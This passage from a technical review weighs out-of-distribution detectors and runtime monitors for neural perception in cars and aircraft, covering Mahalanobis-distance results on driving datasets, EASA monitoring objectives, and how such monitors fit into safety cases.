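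The Mahalanobis distance also became worse at separating wrong pixels from correct ones as the network's errors increased. For the DeepLab ResNet, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.88 on Cityscapes to between 0.69 and 0.73 on A2D2 and BDD100K. With PSPNet, tightening the threshold sometimes raised the risk, which means that the detector was removing a larger share of the correct pixels than of the wrong ones. These results strongly support the sceptics, because a detector is most needed on data where the network makes many errors.

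However, some of these errors are not dangerous. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does. For example, it separates drivable cobblestones from ordinary road surface, so a network that labels cobblestones as road makes an error that would not matter to a driver. Some BDD100K cameras also do not point straight ahead.

The favourable results need the same caution. Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds between the smallest and largest distance in each image, and they acknowledge that this would be infeasible in a moving car. Coverage also treats all pixels alike, but losing 1.3% of a Cityscapes image means losing about 28,000 pixels, enough to contain a pedestrian 100 pixels wide and 200 tall. Henriksson and colleagues note that rejecting a prediction doesn't remove the risk, and that the vehicle should proceed with caution after a rejection.

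The study also measured distances between softmax outputs rather than feature vectors, so its detector could not use any information that softmax had discarded. It predates the feature scaling that Müller and Hein proposed in 2025. A current version might do better, but the 2024 result is a reason not to assume it would.

### What the guidance asks for

Aviation has the more detailed guidance on monitors. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, provided the network stays fixed after approval. Several of its objectives concern monitoring:

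- The system can check that its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution.
- It can check that its outputs stay within the specified performance limits and reach the specified level of confidence.
- The results of these checks are among the data to be recorded.
- Users have procedures for handling the monitor's outputs, and get information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act.

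A detector that scores one frame at a time cannot fully meet the "range and distribution" requirement. If a system is tested with rain in 5% of flights and then enters service somewhere with rain in half of them, every frame may resemble the test data, but the distribution has changed, and so has the expected error rate. To detect this, a team would have to compare scores collected over weeks with those from testing. EASA cites this kind of drift as an example of what recorded data should help to reveal.

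None of these objectives specifies a scoring method or a maximum miss rate. An applicant could use a Mahalanobis score, a histogram score or simple limits on brightness and position to meet the objective on inputs, as long as the evidence was good enough.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, identify the system's internal representation of its situation as a further target in the same guidance. They trained a vision transformer to locate runway corners and broke its features into 512 recurring patterns. They classed patterns that appear equally across images from two simulators and two satellite sources as content, such as runway edges, and the rest as style, such as haze or colour. A simple classifier then predicts from the active patterns whether the network has found enough of the runway to be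 trusted.

This monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 using 34 patterns, 78% of them content. It directly addresses the sceptics' objection because it checks for signs that the network can do its task, not only that the image is unusual. The test data were artificial, so the result shows that the idea works in principle but is little evidence of how well it would work in flight.

EASA is still developing its rules. It published the guidance above in March 2024 and proposed a successor, Issue 03, in June 2026 (EASA, 2026), taking comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent during the operation. If nobody is there to respond to a warning, the alarm would have to trigger a safe response by itself.

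A separate proposal from November 2025 would turn the trustworthiness framework into detailed specifications in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

For cars, Henriksson and colleagues point to three standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, but studies found that most of its methods don't suit neural networks. That was part of the reason for ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, was still in preparation when they wrote. Their limits of 15% risk and 50% coverage, which don't come from any of these standards, illustrate how a team could turn a general duty to reduce risk into a requirement it can test.

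### The monitor in a safety case

Cima and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot generally rest mainly on the monitor. Such a case would treat the network as untrusted and rely on a trusted monitor to catch its failures and switch to a simple backup. But there may be no safe backup, since stopping on a runway, for example, is not safe. Recognising danger may also take a monitor as complex as the network, in which case the effort would be better spent on the network. Even with a perfect monitor, the safety case would show only that failures will be noticed, not that the system will do its job.

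Suppose a landing system meets a dangerous unfamiliar input once in 100 flight hours, the network gets half of these inputs wrong, and the detector catches 90% of the errors. One error would then get through every 2,000 hours on average, a tenth of the rate without the detector. Valentin and colleagues cite a target for large aircraft of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If every error that got through were catastrophic, other safeguards would still have to reduce the rate by a factor of 500,000 to meet that target.

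The 90% would also be hard to defend, because a team can measure it only for hazards it has examples of. A careful team would claim credit in its safety case only for the conditions it tested, even though the detector may catch other hazards too.

Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system in which a neural network finds the centreline and a monitor can stop the aircraft for any of three reasons: satellite and inertial navigation place it too far off course, a conventional vision program disagrees with the network, or an OOD detector finds the image unfamiliar. The designers did not trust the OOD detector enough to use it to enforce safety. The level C argument for the runway-sign classifier likewise rests on comparing two networks rather than on OOD detection.

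If the safety argument depends on the OOD detector, it also needs strong evidence that the detector works. Cima and colleagues would assign a high assurance level to the network, its tracking software and the OOD monitor together. This favours detectors with a small, fixed calculation, such as plain Mahalanobis distance or a histogram score.

An OOD detector can also support a safety case without intervening. Hodge and colleagues suggest including how often and how accurately it detects OOD data among the criteria for releasing the software. After release, the team can use the detector's log to spot when the assumptions behind the safety case no longer hold, for example because roads have changed, and then retrain the network and revise the case. Henriksson and colleagues propose that if the network can't meet its requirements in a new location even with rejection, the team should collect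 more data or exclude the location from the ODD. False alarms are much less of a problem in these uses than in emergency braking, because an engineer can review them at a desk.

### Evidence that would decide the dispute

The sceptics predict that a monitor trained to recognise the network's errors will leave a lower residual hazard than an OOD detector that reduces availability by the same amount, including on hazards absent from the monitor's training data. The defenders predict that the monitor's advantage will shrink or reverse on those hazards, because it has only learned what past errors look like.

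Testing whether OOD detection prevents dangerous errors requires a network that makes few errors on ordinary inputs, since those errors would otherwise dominate the result, and OOD inputs in roughly the proportion a vehicle would meet them. The comparison should include softmax confidence, which needs no extra computation, and random rejection, which would have immediately revealed the density monitor's poor performance in the runway experiment.

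A test of whether
 detection prevents dangerous errors should measure harm rather than wrong labels, by letting the alarm trigger the real fallback and recording collisions or failed landings, including any that the fallback causes. The simulated braking system described in the case for kernel density estimation came fairly close to this, since its detector raised an alarm before all 27 collisions with a cyclist. But the test did not compare the detector with the network's own confidence or with a monitor trained on errors.

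It would take a long time to learn from road data alone whether catching unusual inputs prevents dangerous errors. Distinguishing a monitor that catches half of a network's dangerous errors from one that catches 70% requires about 100 such errors. If the network makes one every 1,000 hours, collecting 100 takes 100,000 hours of driving. The first convincing answer will probably come from simulators and staged hazards, with the hazards chosen by people who did not build the monitors.
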